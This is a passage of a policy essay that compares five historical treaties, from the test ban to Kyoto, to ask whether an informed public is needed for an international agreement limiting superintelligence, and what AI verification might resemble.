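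But the protesters could have influenced what the West asked for without influencing Gorbachev's decision to agree. Protest and worried allies help explain why Reagan opened talks in 1981 and why he proposed the zero option. Some American officials liked the proposal because they expected Moscow to reject it, which would have pleased the public without requiring any concessions. When Gorbachev accepted, they could not easily refuse their own offer. His reasons included the deployed missiles, a weak economy and a wish for better relations. Reagan had his own reasons, since he disliked nuclear weapons more than many of his advisers did. Reed's claim that activists created a climate for arms reductions therefore fits the opening of the talks better than their success.

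People outside government may also have influenced the Soviet side. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to argue that peace activists and scientists from several countries affected Soviet policy on nuclear weapons. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov told a forum in Moscow that the Soviet Union should stop making arms cuts conditional on limits to American missile defence. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that condition for the INF talks. The timing alone doesn't show that Sakharov influenced the decision, but if people like him helped, they did so by persuading officials in a country where voters had no say.

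### A ban on biological weapons with little mass pressure

No movement comparable to SANE or the freeze campaign had demanded the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up these weapons and destroy its stocks, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972.

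There was some public pressure, but it mostly concerned chemical weapons. In 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve agent drifted off the site. Critics at home and abroad also attacked the American use of tear gas and toxic herbicides in Vietnam. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treats that criticism as a likely factor in Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons. It calls the sheep deaths a less plausible motive than the fear that poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American trials had shown that such weapons could kill on a huge scale, but Nixon's announcement suggested to other governments that they weren't worth having.

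Scientists were much more involved than voters. Thousands of scientists signed a petition in 1967 asking President Johnson to review the policy on chemical and biological weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later argued against germ weapons to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. This resembles the narrower version of MIRI's claim, in which policymakers have to understand the danger and the public only helps.

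Chemical weapons angered the public more than biological weapons did, but governments gave up biological weapons first. A full ban on chemical weapons did not open for signature until 1993. Military planners valued chemical weapons more because biological weapons were slow and hard to control. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so Nixon's generals could do without the biological weapons he gave up.

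The convention was also weak. It included no inspections, and a country that suspected a violation could complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to draw lessons for AI, and non-compliance is one of its four points of comparison. Under a treaty on superintelligence, a single hidden violation could matter far more than the Soviet one did.

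More public pressure might not have made the treaty verifiable. Inspecting laboratories is difficult because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and Moscow had resisted foreign inspectors even during the fallout scare. But because almost nobody was following the issue, neither government faced much political backlash for signing a treaty without a way to check compliance.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

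In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. The industry called this an untested hypothesis, but many Americans changed what they bought. Sales of aerosol sprays had fallen by half by 1978, according to The Attic's *How the World Saved the Planet* (2025), a popular history. Consumers cannot have caused all of that fall, because Oregon had passed a ban in 1975 and the federal government began requiring warning labels in 1977.

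Some companies stopped using CFCs before they were required to. SC Johnson, which makes household products, recalls that it removed them from its production lines in June 1975, while another executive in the industry urged it not to act on "emotion". In 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission and two other federal agencies announced a phase-out of CFCs.

The Montreal Protocol came ten years later, in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, gave developing countries ten more years and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier, but negotiators signed before researchers published the strongest evidence that CFCs had caused it. They acted partly on a forecast, as negotiators would have to with superintelligence.

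Dialogue Earth disputes the common view that public alarm produced the Montreal Protocol. In an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988, ozone depletion ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water, and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern. The United States had already signed the protocol by then, so the poll is good evidence that intense public concern was unnecessary in 1987. It is weaker evidence about the 1970s, when consumers and state legislatures had acted first.

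The early public reaction may have contributed to an international agreement by changing the interests of industry. American CFC producers had already lost most of their aerosol market and faced the threat of more domestic rules, so an international agreement would at least bind their European competitors too. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) trace how DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, came to support one. CFCs were becoming less profitable, the company had identified promising substitutes, and global limits would create a market for these more expensive chemicals. They attribute DuPont's support to these economic interests together with the political impact of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home.

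Public concern therefore played an indirect role. It helped bring about rules in one country, those rules changed what a powerful company wanted, and the company then helped win an international agreement after most people had turned to other problems. A poll taken in the year of the treaty would not have shown this influence. The process also depended on substitutes for CFCs. If refrigerators could not have been made without CFCs, consumers who gave up hairspray might have objected to giving up refrigerators, and DuPont would have had nothing new to sell.

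### Kyoto and the Senate

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrial countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The American target was 7% below the 1990 level for 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no binding targets.

Most Americans wanted to do something about climate change. In a New York Times poll in November 1997, about two thirds said the country should cut its emissions regardless of what other countries did. In 2002, after President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations found that 64% thought the United States should take part. But few voters made climate a priority, and many people misunderstood the problem. Ann Bostrom and colleagues reported in 1994 that people often confused global warming with the hole in the ozone layer.

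The Senate had already voted 95–0, on 25 July 1997, to set its terms for climate agreements (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*, 1997). The resolution opposed signing any agreement that would bind industrial countries without also binding developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, sponsored it, and the Congressional Record (1997) lists both Democrats and Republicans among those who joined him.

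The Byrd-Hagel resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. One senator warned that year that exempting developing countries "would surely bring about the treaty's defeat", according to the Congressional Record. The negotiators must have known about this opposition, because several senators travelled to Kyoto with the American delegation, as Byrd noted in *Global Climate Change* (1998), a speech in the Congressional Record. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the Kyoto Protocol, notes in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* that President Clinton never submitted it for approval. Heritage also cites official projections that compliance would cost between $100 billion and $397 billion a year.

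The 95–0 vote makes the Senate look more hostile to a treaty than it was. John Kerry, who wanted stronger climate policy, also voted for the resolution, since someone can support a treaty and still want China to join it. But every senator who voted insisted on action by other countries, while many voters told pollsters that they did not. Industry and unions cared about this condition far more than most voters did, so a senator had little to lose by siding with them.

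Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the autumn of 1997, when the Clinton administration and its opponents publicly debated climate change. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. The added attention therefore did not bring the Kyoto Protocol closer to the 67 Senate votes needed for ratification.

### What five cases can prove

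| Agreement | American opinion beforehand | Who pressed for it | What the United States gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Widespread fear of fallout, and 73% in favour of a ban | Activists, allies, and later Kennedy and Khrushchev | Tests above ground, but not new weapons |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Majority support for a freeze, but a movement in decline by 1985 | Protesters and allies at first, then Gorbachev and Reagan | A class of missiles, and freedom from inspection |
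| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Little mass pressure, most of it about chemical weapons | Scientists and officials | Weapons its planners could do without |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Strong reaction to aerosols in the 1970s, modest concern by 1987 | Scientists and regulators, later DuPont | Half of CFC production, with substitutes available |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Majority support for action, but low priority | Environmental groups, European governments and the Clinton administration | Nothing, because it never ratified |

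The claim that no agreement is possible without an informed public is universal, so one counterexample refutes it. The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest candidate. Counting the anger over herbicides and dead sheep as public understanding would stretch the term to cover almost any unease about a related subject. The Soviet Union is also a counterexample if the claim means that every participating country needs an informed public. It signed the first four of these agreements, although its citizens could not vote its leaders out or read about any of the agreements in a free press.

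It may still be true that governments need an informed public only before they give up something they value highly. Nixon gave up weapons that his planners could do without, DuPont had new chemicals to sell, and the test ban protected the American lead. The INF Treaty required larger concessions, particularly on inspection, and followed the largest protests of the five cases. This fits the narrower claim, but one case can't establish it, especially since the protests had subsided before the two governments agreed.

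Kyoto shows that majority support is not enough, as does the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the US Senate rejected in 1999 even though large majorities of Americans favoured it in polls. Someone who thinks public understanding is essential could answer that this support was shallow, and that voters who understood the issue and cared about it would have punished senators at the ballot box. That may be right, and if so, campaigners for an AI treaty should take little comfort from polls showing support in principle.

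The cases can't show how often public concern comes first. Strong public concern clearly preceded two of the four agreements that the United States joined. Even if those four were a random sample of all such agreements, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 93% (a 95% confidence interval). They aren't a random sample, because they are famous cases, remembered partly because they make good stories about protest, diplomacy or science.

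To learn whether concern helps, a researcher would have to compare how often governments reach agreements when the public is worried and when it isn't. That comparison has to include failures as well as successes, but historians rarely write about treaties that no one demanded or negotiated. Knopf's analysis comes closest, since it examines when the United States did and did not seek talks. Its result suggests that public pressure helps, at least at the start.

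The cases give more support to the idea that policymakers have to understand the danger. In all four agreements that the United States joined, some officials knew a great deal about the technology and had scientists advising them. In a 2019 comparison of military AI with nuclear weapons, Matthijs Maas similarly argued that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. But officials also understood climate change well enough in 1997, and that did not secure the 67 Senate votes needed to approve the Kyoto Protocol.

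### How far AI resembles each case

Writers on AI policy have drawn on many of these precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals based on the INF Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and several international institutions. Some of the proposals combine features of different treaties and institutions to suit AI's particular problems.

The test ban is a good comparison for how people become alarmed, because fallout was a visible by-product of a weapon that most people could not picture being used. Chatbot scandals and data centres are similarly visible signs of an industry whose most dangerous product does not exist yet. An AI treaty that capped only computation could also have the same weakness as the test ban, since companies could keep improving their algorithms just as weapons designers kept testing underground.

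Limits on AI seem harder to verify than limits on missiles but easier than limits on biological weapons. Inspectors can count missiles and watch factory gates. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they need so much electricity and so many specialised chips. Research on algorithms is more like biological research, because a small team can do it and the same work can serve harmless purposes. An agreement that covered only data centres might resemble the INF Treaty, while one that also covered research would face the verification problem that the Biological Weapons Convention never solved. Wasil and colleagues compare the powers each agreement grants and how countries have broken it, which is a sensible way to approach the choice.

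The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent but probably the least similar to an agreement on AI. A few companies dominate the most advanced AI, as a few dominated CFCs, and some AI company leaders now say they want a slowdown. But DuPont was leaving a declining business for a more profitable one, while AI companies' business is growing and it is unclear what they could sell instead of more capable AI. Existing models and specialised systems might be a partial substitute, but investors who expect superintelligence would still lose most of what they are paying for.

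An AI treaty that bound China from the start, as MIRI's draft would, could avoid the objection that blocked Kyoto in the Senate. It would also be harder to negotiate, because China would need a reason to accept. Khrushchev signed the test ban treaty while American officials were presenting it to the Senate as a way of staying ahead, and his colleagues removed him a year later. Stone thought the one-sided bargain ensured his removal, although failed harvests and the retreat from Cuba had also damaged him. A Chinese leader who agreed to freeze an American lead in AI would have to defend a similar bargain. If China believed it was ahead, the American president would have that problem instead.

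None of these agreements required a country to stop developing a technology that its government expected to determine who would dominate the world. Nuclear weapons came closest, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept building them. A full halt to developing superintelligence would therefore require more of governments than any of the five treaties did. That is a reason to think it might need more public support than they had, and to doubt that public support would be enough.

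The campaigns also took a long time. Nine years passed between the contamination of the Japanese fishing boat and the test ban, eight between NATO's decision and the INF Treaty, and 13 between Molina and Rowland's warning and Montreal. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature less than two and a half years after Nixon's announcement. If superintelligence could arrive by 2028, as Jurkovic expects, only that last timetable is close to fast enough. But the convention had no inspections, and one of its main signatories secretly broke it.
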